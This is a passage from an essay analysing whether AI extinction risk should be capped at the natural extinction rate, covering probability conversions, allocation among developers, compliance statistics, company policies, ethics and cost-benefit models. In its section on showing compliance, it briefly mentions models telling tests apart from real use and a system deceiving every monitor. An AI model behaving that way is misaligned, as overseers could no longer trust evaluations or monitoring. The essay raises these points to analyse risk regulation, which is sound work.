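Published estimates of AI risk usually cover a longer period than a year, so they need converting. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on aligning AI with human intentions, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. If the chance is exactly 10% and the yearly risk is constant, the chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9. This gives a yearly risk of

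1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

or about 1%. The table compares this risk, and the one-off risk of 1 in 10,000, with a ceiling of 1 in a million per year and with Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million.

| Risk of extinction | Period charged | Risk per year | Compared with 1 in a million | Compared with 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 year | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times higher | 10,000 times higher |
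| 1 in 10,000 | 100 years | 1 in a million | equal | 100 times higher |
| 10% | 10 years | about 1 in 95 | about 10,000 times higher | about 1 million times higher |
| 10% | 100 years | about 1 in 950 | about 1,000 times higher | about 100,000 times higher |

A risk of 1% per year would be 100 times the loosest annual ceiling anyone is likely to propose, 1 in 10,000. To meet a ceiling of 1 in a million a year, AI could carry a risk of at most 1 in 100,000 over the decade. Even if Hubinger's estimate is 100 times too high and the risk over the decade is 0.1%, AI would still exceed that ceiling by a factor of 100.

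### Dividing the ceiling among developers

The ceiling could apply to all AI together, to each developer or to each model. Twelve companies published safety frameworks for their most advanced systems in 2025, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). Suppose twelve developers each run three models, the models' risks are independent, and the natural rate is 1 in a million per year.

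| The ceiling applies to | Limit for each developer | Limit for each model | Risk AI may add per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI together | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 36 million | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| Each developer | 1 in a million | 1 in 3 million | 12 in a million | 98,000 |
| Each model | 3 in a million | 1 in a million | 36 in a million | 295,000 |

Only the first version keeps AI as a whole within the natural rate. If each model had its own ceiling, the total extinction rate could rise to 37 times the natural rate even if every company complied. A company could also raise its allowance by splitting one product into several models.

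The number of models may become much larger. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the European Union's code of practice for AI assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies. But their statement, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, mentions estimates that hundreds of models will soon pass the computing threshold at which EU law presumes a model to be among the riskiest. If 300 models were each allowed a risk of 1 in a million per year, together they could add a risk of about 1 in 3,300 per year.

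Regulators have had to combine limits before. The American space industry once had separate limits for the explosive debris, toxic gas and blast wave from a rocket launch, each set at 30 in a million. As Koessler and colleagues describe, the industry replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three dangers together, which left the total almost unchanged. The change simplified licensing. Dividing a ceiling among AI companies would be harder, because one launch operator controls all three dangers, whereas no AI company controls its competitors.

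An equal division would also shrink every developer's share whenever a new company entered the market. A thirteenth developer would reduce each limit from 1 in 12 million to 1 in 13 million, which could make an existing system illegal even though it hadn't changed.

Adding up the risks can overstate the danger if they have a common cause. Suppose all twelve developers use the same training method, which has a 1 in a million chance of a flaw that would make the first powerful system cause extinction. If no system would cause extinction without that flaw, the total risk is 1 in a million, however many developers there are. Adding can also understate the danger, because models may be more dangerous in combination. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that testing models one at a time may miss risks that appear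 only when they interact.

A limit on each developer raises another difficulty, because a careful company that stops may leave AI development to careless ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. Anthropic had earlier committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now distinguishes what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

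This argument works only if the developer's safety research removes more risk than the developer adds. Suppose a careful developer adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times the ceiling, and a careless one adds 1 in 1,000. If the careful developer's research cuts the careless one's risk by 2%, it removes 2 in 100,000, so forcing the careful developer to stop would increase the total risk. If the research cuts that risk by only 0.5%, it removes 0.5 in 100,000, and forcing the careful developer to stop would reduce the total.

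Every developer has an incentive to believe it is more careful than its competitors. Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies may take into account the risk they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A ceiling on the industry's total risk would avoid this, but only a government, or several acting together, could enforce it.

### Credit for the dangers AI removes

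A developer could at most double its risk allowance by claiming credit for protecting people from asteroids and volcanoes, because the credit can't exceed the natural extinction rate. Doubling the allowance would hardly help a technology whose risk is 10,000 times the ceiling.

Removing natural risk also takes a long time to offset a one-off risk. If launching a system carries a 1 in 10,000 risk and then removes all natural risk, for the first 100 years humanity's chance of having survived is lower than it would have been without the launch. After that, it is higher. With a 10% risk, it stays lower for about 105,000 years.

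McAleese reached the same conclusion about delay in 2022. He guessed that a superintelligent system built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to make the risk negligible. On these figures, each year of delay lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, which is 10,000 times the natural risk humanity faces during that extra year, which he puts at 0.0001%.

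Both inputs about AI are rough guesses, but they could be badly wrong without changing the result. Even if a year of research reduced the risk from AI by only 0.01 percentage points, that reduction would still be a hundred times the natural extinction risk during the year of waiting.

Credit for reducing man-made risks could be much larger. McAleese uses Ord's estimates to add nuclear war, climate change and other continuing dangers to the natural ones, and gets a total of about 0.003% per year. This is about 1/300 of his yearly benefit from delay. He calculates that humanity could wait 1,000 years without much risk from these dangers, although at 0.003% per year the total would be about 3%.

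Apart from AI, Ord assigns the most risk to other new technologies, such as engineered diseases. He puts their combined risk at about 8% this century, or roughly 1 in 1,200 per year. An AI system that removed this risk would get more than 800 times as much credit as one that removed all natural risk. That credit would still be less than Ord's 10% estimate for AI. The remaining two percentage points, spread over the century, would be about 200 times a ceiling of 1 in a million per year.

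A regulator would also have good reasons not to grant the full 8%. The benefits depend on the system working as its developer hopes, but people face the risk of the launch either way. AI may increase some of the dangers it is supposed to reduce, since a model that helps researchers design vaccines might also help somebody design a disease. And people could reduce these dangers without superintelligent AI, for example by slowing the riskiest technologies and speeding up protective ones, as McAleese favours. A developer should therefore get credit only for what its system adds to such efforts.

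Allowing this kind of credit would also make the ceiling depend on how dangerous people have made the world, so a company could claim a larger allowance after every advance in biological weapons.

### Showing that a system complies

An engineer who runs a test many times without a failure can't conclude that failure is impossible. If each trial has a probability p of failing, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5%, a common cut-off in statistics, gives

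p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To support a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials, and Russell's figure of 1 in 100 million would take 300 million.

Each year that the world lives with a technology is one trial of its yearly extinction rate. The survival bounds on natural risk use the same reasoning, but humans have about two million years of experience with volcanoes and almost none with advanced AI. Surviving the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 rules out only a yearly risk above about 53%, and for most of that time AI systems were much weaker than the ones people fear.

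Running a million copies of a system for one year would not provide a million years of evidence, because the copies share the same training, and so probably the same flaws, and they all act in the same world. Tests in isolation could also miss dangerous abilities before release, because models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns.

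Developers could try to make up for the shortage of evidence by testing safeguards separately, as nuclear engineers do with pumps and valves, and multiplying the failure rates. This multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail at once. If each passes 300 trials, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, multiplying the four rates gives 1 in 100 million after only 1,200 trials. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single cause defeats all four, such as a system clever enough to deceive every monitor, the combined failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000.

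Grilo's tiny figure for supervolcanoes depended on his reasoning being right, and the same would be true of any developer's calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the effect. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, so that the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1 in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

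A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all checked as carefully as the best ones do. Errors in simple arithmetic are common too. About 1% to 2% of hospital drug doses are wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the dose.

The problem is worse for AI than for particle colliders. Even if the physicists' safety argument had been flawed, a disaster would have been very unlikely, because dangerous strangelets probably can't exist. If a developer's safety argument is flawed, the risk may return to something like the experts' estimates. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and a risk of 1% per year if there is one, the formula gives a risk of at least 1 in 100,000 per year, even if the developer calculated a risk of zero. That is ten times a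 ceiling of 1 in a million and 1,000 times Russell's limit.

Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both fail with a probability of 1 in a million, and the same 1% risk then contributes only 1 in 100 million per year. A developer could in principle barely meet Russell's limit this way, but two arguments about the same AI system are likely to share assumptions, such as the assumption that it behaved honestly in tests.

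Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculation puts a risk close to zero, the true risk can be only slightly lower than the calculated one but could be much higher. This is their reply to the objection that the true risk could equally be lower.

Despite these difficulties, people still have to judge the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings before it was lost in 1986. They had to rely on informed judgement, and so does anyone deciding about AI, because carrying on as before is also a choice. Judgement may be good enough to establish that a risk is well above 1 in a million, since the usual estimates are thousands of times higher, but it can't reliably distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in 100 million.

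### Limits in company policies and European rules

In 2024, sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable. They could define these thresholds by a model's abilities or safeguards instead of by the probability of harm, and most have defined them by ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine company policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Two of the nine, xAI and Magic, put unusual weight on numerical test scores, which measure how well a model performs a task, not how likely it is to cause deaths.

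Anthropic's policy, in the version effective 8 July 2026, also mixes precise and imprecise terms. One threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research, and another is a model that could replace the company's researchers at no more than about five times the cost. The safety standard is much less precise. For several dangers, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that users or attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it attaches no probability to either phrase.

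Anthropic promises to publish a report on its risks every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify them. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' systems are dangerous anyway, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy aimed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. An outsider couldn't tell from either approach whether Anthropic considers a risk of 1 in a million acceptable.

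The European code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they may do so in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". They also agree to define levels of risk, add a safety margin and release a model only if they judge the overall risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies set the acceptable level themselves but must do so in advance, which stops them from relaxing it just before a release.

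A company could not satisfy the code just by adopting the natural ceiling. For the main risks the code specifies, companies have to define the levels by what a model can do, although they may add estimates of risk. The levels also have to be measurable, and nobody can measure an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million per year.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which lists Russell among its many contributors, does not set an official limit. The Australian department explains that the report series summarises evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues find that most risk management by AI companies remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes an expert survey and a public consultation on thresholds, which suggests that governments were still discussing how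 to set them.

### Whether to set a number anyway

Koessler and colleagues make the fullest case for limits on the probability of harm, which they call risk thresholds. A limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to look at an estimate and then decide it is acceptable. Different dangers can be measured in the same unit, so a regulator can also see whether a company is spending too much on preventing cyberattacks and too little on preventing biological attacks. The limit doesn't prescribe a method, so developers can adopt better safeguards without waiting for new rules.

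Koessler and colleagues' main argument against such limits is that risks from AI are hard to estimate. There are few past accidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have intelligence about possible attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest using outside assessors and having different people judge each step towards a disaster, so that no single person can adjust the final estimate.

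Choosing a number for the ceiling is also hard. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of existing limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. The limits range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. A natural ceiling of 1 in a million per year would match the loosest of them, even though extinction would kill eight million times as many people. Many of the existing limits apply to a single activity or site, so the total risk a country tolerates is higher. The comparison still suggests that the ceiling is lenient by the standards of other industries.

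Raman and colleagues also want limits but do not propose a probability. They recommend thresholds that are "good, not perfect", with a wide safety margin, and suggest further testing whenever the upper end of an estimate exceeds the threshold. That standard would be hard to meet for extinction risk. If a developer's estimate ran from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000 per year, the upper end would exceed a ceiling of 1 in a million by a factor of 1,000.

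Koessler and colleagues would allow a higher limit for a technology that does more good, while Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. Both groups agree that companies shouldn't have the final say. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds, and almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment when a model crossed one.

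For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, without letting either kind of estimate decide the matter alone. The natural ceiling could be used this way. Suppose experts judge that models with a certain ability would, without safeguards, add an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. To meet a ceiling of 1 in a million, the safeguards would have to stop at least 99 of every 100 potential catastrophes. To meet Russell's limit, they would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000.

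By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 300 realistic trials without a failure to support the first claim and about 30,000 to support the second. Both are achievable, unlike 300 million years of experience. But the trials would test only the safeguards, so the starting figure of 1 in 10,000 would still be a judgement. If the true figure were 1 in 100, safeguards that seemed to meet the ceiling would leave a risk 100 times higher than the ceiling.

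## Can a hazard nobody chose set the limit for one people create?

A ceiling set at the natural extinction rate would let AI double the natural risk. Most earlier proposals for measuring a man-made hazard against a background one were stricter, and regulators adopted only some of them.

| Case | Baseline | Size of the allowance | Adopted? | Are the two hazards alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation from nuclear facilities | Natural radiation | About a third of the natural dose | Yes, as a binding limit | Yes, the same kind of exposure |
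| Reactor accidents | Ordinary accidents, mostly man-made | 0.1% | Yes, as a goal | Partly, since both kill individuals |
| Particle colliders | Asteroid impacts | Smaller, or very small in comparison | No | No |
| Spacecraft leaving Earth | Microbes carried by meteorites | "Substantially smaller" | No | Yes |
| AI | All natural extinction risks, or asteroids alone | Equal | No | No |

American regulators did accept parity for nuclear workers, whose radiation dose limit was meant to make the job about as dangerous as other jobs. But those workers are paid for taking the risk and can resign, whereas nobody can opt out of extinction.

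Asteroids also provide no evidence about how AI behaves, so the case for the ceiling rests entirely on moral argument.

### The case for the ceiling

A person killed by an AI system loses as much as a person killed by an asteroid, and extinction from either cause ends the same future. If the two extinction rates are equal, so are the expected losses. That is a good reason to compare the two risks on one scale and not to treat AI as worse merely because it is new. But it doesn't show how much loss is acceptable, so it gives no reason to set the limit at the natural rate instead of a tenth of it.

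A second argument is that a risk far below the natural rate hardly changes humanity's prospects. Suppose the natural rate is 1 in a million per year and AI adds 1% of that. Expected survival falls from a million years to about 990,000, and the chance of lasting a million years falls from 36.8% to 36.4%. This is a strong argument for allowing AI a small fraction of the natural rate, but not for allowing a risk equal to it, which would halve expected survival.

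The ceiling is also attractive because interested parties don't set it: neither AI companies nor their critics can change how often supervolcanoes erupt. The companies gain from a loose limit, and campaigners who want to stop AI gain from a strict one. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, found that government agencies commonly define acceptable levels of risk in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. AI companies still mostly choose their own levels.

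The parties can choose among estimates of how deadly volcanic eruptions are, and the natural extinction rate varies by a factor of millions depending on which estimate they use. A developer would have a financial interest in choosing experts who think nature is dangerous, because a higher natural rate raises the ceiling on AI risk. The ceiling is independent of the parties only once someone neutral has set the estimate.

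### Enduring a hazard and accepting it

People live with asteroids and volcanoes because they can't stop all of them, which is different from agreeing to the risk. In *Fallacies of Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls it the "sheer size fallacy" to argue that people who accept one risk should accept any smaller one. The smaller risk may be easier to avoid or bring no benefit. Kent objected to the asteroid test on similar grounds.

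Ordinary safety policy suggests that natural extinction risk is worth paying to reduce. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, removing an extinction risk of 1 in a million per year is worth $10 a year to each person, and removing an asteroid risk of 1 in 100 million is worth 10 cents. Jones built his model for AI but says it could readily be applied to asteroids.

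A supporter of the ceiling can reply that the natural rate is useful even if nobody has accepted it, because it is an example of a negligible risk. People who know about supervolcanoes still have children and save for retirement. If a risk of that size doesn't change their decisions, an equal risk from AI shouldn't either.

This reply is reasonable from one person's point of view but less convincing for a regulator, who is deciding about 8,200 expected deaths a year. People's calm about supervolcanoes may also come from ignorance or helplessness.

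### Justifying a risk to the people who bear it

A company that endangers people owes them a reason, whereas an asteroid wrongs nobody because nobody sent it. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson starts from a person's right not to be exposed to danger by others. Since a strict right would forbid driving, he accepts exposing a person to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each gains from a system that lets everyone drive.

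AI fits Hansson's condition poorly at present. A farmer with no internet access bears the same extinction risk as a shareholder in an AI company and can't impose a comparable risk in return. AI could still meet the condition if its benefits, such as better medicine, reached the farmer too. Developers could therefore be allowed to run one AI system but not another with the same extinction risk, whereas a ceiling on risk alone would permit both or neither. Fischhoff's proposal that a technology should leave every member of society better off leads to the same result.

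The usual remedies for imposed risk are also missing. A factory's neighbours can move away, and a court can make its owner pay for injuries. People could not move away from a risk of human extinction, and there would be nobody left to compensate afterwards.

One reply is that the developers would die as well. A factory owner may live far from the smoke, but an AI company's chief executive has as much to lose as anyone else, which should encourage care. This gives some protection, but how much depends on who decides. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to probably decide for everyone. They think these people's public statements and careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Competition may also push them to gamble.

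A better reply is that any duty to justify a risk needs a lower limit. Calogero's example of a tiny risk is breathing, and nobody can ask eight billion people for permission to do that. The natural rate might serve as the limit. But a risk equal to the natural rate would double humanity's chance of extinction, which is hardly too small to need justifying, so the limit would have to be well below that rate.

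### A baseline that moves

If the ceiling follows the current natural rate, better protection against asteroids tightens the limit on AI, and discovering a new natural hazard loosens it. The table compares this rule with two alternatives. All figures are in millionths per year, and the last three columns give the risk that AI is allowed to add.

| Rule | Natural risk is 1 | Better defences cut it to 0.5 | A new hazard raises it to 3 |
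|---|---|---|---|
| Match the current natural rate | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Match a fixed historical average of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the total at or below 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The first rule seems to move the limit in the wrong direction. If astronomers find that the natural risk is three times what they had thought, developers may add three times as much risk, and the total reaches 6 in a million. A regulator who cared about the total would instead allow developers less risk, as in the last row. Under the first rule, an AI system that learned to deflect asteroids might also put itself over the limit, because lowering the natural rate lowers the limit too.

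The first rule is easier to defend than these examples suggest, because a one-off extinction risk reduces humanity's expected survival by fewer years when its future is short anyway. At a natural rate of 1 in a million per year, a one-off risk of 1 in 10,000 shortens expected survival by about 100 years. At 3 in a million, the same risk shortens it by only 33. Somebody who wants to limit the expected years lost can therefore defend an allowance that rises with the natural rate. The argument doesn't apply to people alive today, who have at most a few decades to lose and would lose nearly the same amount at either natural rate.

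Regulators can avoid most of the difficulty by freezing the baseline at a long-run average, as in the middle row. New telescopes and deflection missions then change the actual danger without changing the limit. But the rule no longer compares AI with any risk people currently face, so supporters have to explain why a fixed number derived from natural hazards is still the right limit after those hazards have changed.

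### One allowance and many technologies

The argument for the ceiling is not specific to AI. A laboratory that engineers viruses could claim the same allowance, and so could a company that wanted to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Each would increase the total risk by another full natural extinction rate.

The technologies also overlap. If an AI system designs a virus and a laboratory makes it, a regulator has to count the risk against the limit for AI, the limit for biotechnology, or both. Each industry would prefer to count it against the other's limit, and if both succeeded in excluding it from their own, neither limit would cover it.

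A single allowance for all human-made risk would stop separate allowances from adding up to more than the ceiling, but on Ord's estimates the risk from new technologies other than AI is already roughly 800 times that allowance. No risk from AI would be acceptable until those other risks had fallen enormously. That might be the right result, but the same rule would also block a harmless new technology because of the risks from older ones.

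The alternative is to give each technology a much smaller share. If each were limited to 0.1% of the natural rate, the same fraction as in the reactor goals, a thousand technologies at their limits would double the total risk. A regulator who wanted to give a more useful technology a larger share would have to compare benefits, which the ceiling was meant to make unnecessary.

### Limits from costs and benefits

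Economists who study AI risk usually start from benefits. They imagine a planner who compares expected wellbeing with and without the technology. If W₀ is total wellbeing without AI, W₁ is total wellbeing if AI succeeds, and extinction counts as zero, the planner should go ahead as long as (1 − p)W₁ is greater than W₀. The largest tolerable one-off risk is then

p* = 1 − W₀/W₁

If AI would double total wellbeing, the limit is 50%. If it would raise wellbeing by 1%, the limit is about 1%.

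How much wellbeing rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. At 2, wellbeing has a maximum, and each doubling halves the remaining distance to it. Someone with a coefficient of 2 therefore has much less reason to risk their life to become extremely rich.

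In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculated the tolerable risk for an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, and then for one that also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. Growiec and Prettner assumed that growth would rise from 1.75% to 30%, and they discounted future wellbeing by 3% a year.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth | Jones: 10% growth | Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate |
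|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 45% | 35% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | – | – |
| 2 | 1 in 87,000 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | – | 1.9% | 26.5% |

(The text of Growiec and Prettner's paper prints 0.0028% for the second row, but their table gives 0.28%.)

A natural ceiling of 1 in a million per year allows a one-off risk of 1 in 10,000 if a regulator spreads it over a century. Jones's strictest limit is 190 times that, while Growiec and Prettner's is just over a ninth of it. On Growiec and Prettner's figures, raising assumed risk aversion from 1 to 2 is enough to move the tolerable risk from far above the natural ceiling to below it.

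The two studies differ by a factor of about 4,000 at the same coefficient of 2, although Growiec and Prettner assume much faster growth, which should make AI more attractive. The main reason is that they place very different values on the lives people already have. Jones starts from the value that Americans put on their lives, which makes a year of life worth about six times a year's consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum that keeps a person alive. Their published results match a calculation in which people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a coefficient of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an average American.

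In Growiec and Prettner's calculation, people today consume 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death, which is hard to believe. In Jones's version, they consume only seven times that level. Replacing 47,000 with seven, and leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged, raises the tolerable risk from 1 in 87,000 to about 8%. The 1 in 87,000 figure is therefore weak support for a limit near the natural rate.

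Their model also gives a limit for an ongoing annual risk, which is easier to compare with a natural rate. When the danger rises with consumption towards a fixed maximum, the planner accepts a long-run extinction rate of up to about 1 in 11,400 per year at a coefficient of 1.5, slightly above the most conservative survival bound of 1 in 14,000. At a coefficient of 0.7, the planner accepts almost 9% per year.

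Low discounting can push the limits down. With a 3% discount rate and a coefficient of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came no sooner than 196 years after AI took over. At that rate, wellbeing 196 years from now counts for less than 0.3% as much as wellbeing today. When Jones stops discounting the future, the tolerable risk falls to zero if his coefficient is above 1 and AI doesn't help people live longer. This is true even for an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich.

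If AI does help people live longer, the effect reverses. With very low discounting, Jones's planner would accept an extinction risk of about 90% for an AI that made everyone infinitely rich and halved the death rate. Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but longer life keeps its value, and a planner who cares about the distant future counts the benefit to every later generation. A result this extreme is a reason to doubt the method as well as the ceiling, because it accepts a large chance of having no descendants in exchange for longer lives for any who do exist.

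### Small benefits and small risks

In Jones's simplest model, cost-benefit analysis can justify a risk above the ceiling. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, a 2% annual chance of ending the world is as bad as losing 12% of consumption. The planner would therefore never switch on an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs. At a 1% annual risk, the equivalent loss is only 6%, and a planner with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 would run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the accumulated chance of extinction would be about one in three.

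The same reasoning works for much smaller risks. Jones values a year of life in the United States at around $250,000, so a one-off extinction risk of 1 in a million costs each American about 25 cents for every future year. An AI that permanently raised each person's consumption by $100 a year would justify a risk of 1 in 2,500, far more than the ceiling allows. An AI that raised it by a cent a year would justify a risk of only 1 in 25 million. If cost-benefit analysis is right, the ceiling is too strict for very useful systems and too lenient for nearly useless ones.

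Cost-benefit analysis has its own problems. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to stricter limits. He also finds that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, since extra consumption is worth more to them. An extinction risk can't be set separately for each group, so no limit would suit both.

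Jones's cutoffs also assume a choice between AI now and no AI at all. If researchers can make the technology safer by waiting, a 4.9% risk that is tolerable by his cutoffs may still be foolish to take this year. Jones says that calculations like his apply once researchers can no longer lower the risk.

In a later paper, Jones asks how much to spend on lowering extinction risk from AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year of GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Since money can't remove all of the risk from AI, Jones also estimates how effective the spending would be. With a 1% extinction risk over a decade, half of it avoidable, his best guess is that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on prevention, without counting future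 generations. A fixed ceiling would give developers no such reason to keep spending once they had met it.

### How people judge natural and man-made harm

People tend to judge harm more severely when humans cause it. *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments in which participants evaluated the same bad outcome with different causes. Participants rated the same number of birds killed by an oil spill as worse when people were responsible than when nature was. They also judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power after reading identical information about the risks.

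Siegrist and Sütterlin regard this as a bias. The number of dead birds was the same, and participants' feelings about the situation fully accounted for the difference in their ratings. If the researchers are right, the experiments support the first argument for the ceiling, since a rule that treats equal harms equally would correct a common mistake.

The experiments are weaker evidence about what a company may do. Two outcomes can be equally bad when only one involves wrongdoing. Someone might find a death by lightning as sad as a murder and still want the police to focus on murderers. Participants who rated the oil spill as worse may have been expressing blame in the only way the question allowed.

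Surveys about AI ask more directly what risk people would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports the answers of 933 Australians:

- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported delays of 50 years.

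The first answer is hard to convert into an extinction rate. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. For a passenger who takes two flights a year, that is a yearly risk of 1 in 15 million. If AI is instead allowed to cause 150 expected deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, the limit on extinction risk is 1 in 55 million. Both limits are stricter than a ceiling of 1 in a million and looser than Russell's 1 in 100 million. The respondents probably had no particular rate in mind, and their answer may mean only that AI should be very safe.

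In the second answer, half of the respondents refused a 1% risk, so about half were willing to take a risk a million times Russell's limit. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% of them wanted AI to be as safe as flying but would also accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for a large enough reward. People seem to give a strict answer when asked only about safety and a much looser one when benefits are mentioned.

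This counts against Russell's suggestion that 1 in 100 million is roughly what the human race would accept, because many people's answers depend on what they get in return. It doesn't show that a 1% risk would be legitimate, because the half who refused would have to bear it too. A survey of one rich country is also weak evidence of what people in poorer countries would choose, and Jones's model predicts they would choose differently.

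The answers about delay are easier to interpret. A natural extinction rate of 1 in a million a year adds up to 1 in 100,000 over ten years, while the delay in the survey removes 4.5 percentage points of risk, which is 4,500 times as much. Most respondents were therefore right to prefer waiting, if natural extinction was their only worry about waiting. A US poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. That resembles Russell's demand for proof, but we can't tell from the poll what probability of disaster those people would count as safe.

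### A condition for approval or for refusal

A developer could treat staying below the ceiling as sufficient for a technology to go ahead. A regulator could treat it as necessary but not sufficient, so that any technology above the ceiling must stop and one below it must still pass other tests. Kent was attacking the first use, because officials at the particle laboratories were looking for a reason to call their experiments acceptable. Russell mainly intends the second, because he wants to show that current AI is far too dangerous.

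If the ceiling equals the natural extinction rate, staying below it isn't enough to make a risk from AI acceptable. People endure volcanoes, but that doesn't give a company permission to add an equal danger. A company could meet the limit without benefiting the people at risk or taking cheap precautions. And if several technologies each meet it, their combined risk can be several times the natural rate. A ceiling at a thousandth of the natural rate is easier to defend as sufficient, because the added risk changes very little and leaves room for other technologies, but it would still allow a risk that serves no purpose.

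Most of these objections don't count against the ceiling as a necessary condition. Someone who thinks imposed risks need a justification can consistently require one in addition to the ceiling. Several technologies that each stay under the ceiling can together exceed a safe total, but a regulator can limit the total as well. Keeping the baseline fixed solves most of the problems caused by changes in natural hazards.

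The objection that delay forgoes AI's benefits remains. If AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year, as Jones supposes, each year of delay means about 41 million more deaths, or 0.5% of the world's population. If only people now alive count, another year of safety research must lower the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point to save more lives than the delay loses. No research can do that once the risk is below 0.5%, so waiting for it to fall to 1 in a million would lose far more lives than it saved.

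A supporter of the ceiling has two good answers. First, nobody knows whether AI would halve the death rate, and more limited medical tools might achieve much of the same gain without the extinction risk. Second, the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. At a natural extinction rate of 1 in a million per year, humanity can expect to last about a million more years, so even a 0.1% risk of extinction shortens its expected future by a thousand years. Whether AI should have to meet the natural rate before anyone may build it depends heavily on how to weigh those future years against the lives an earlier start might save.
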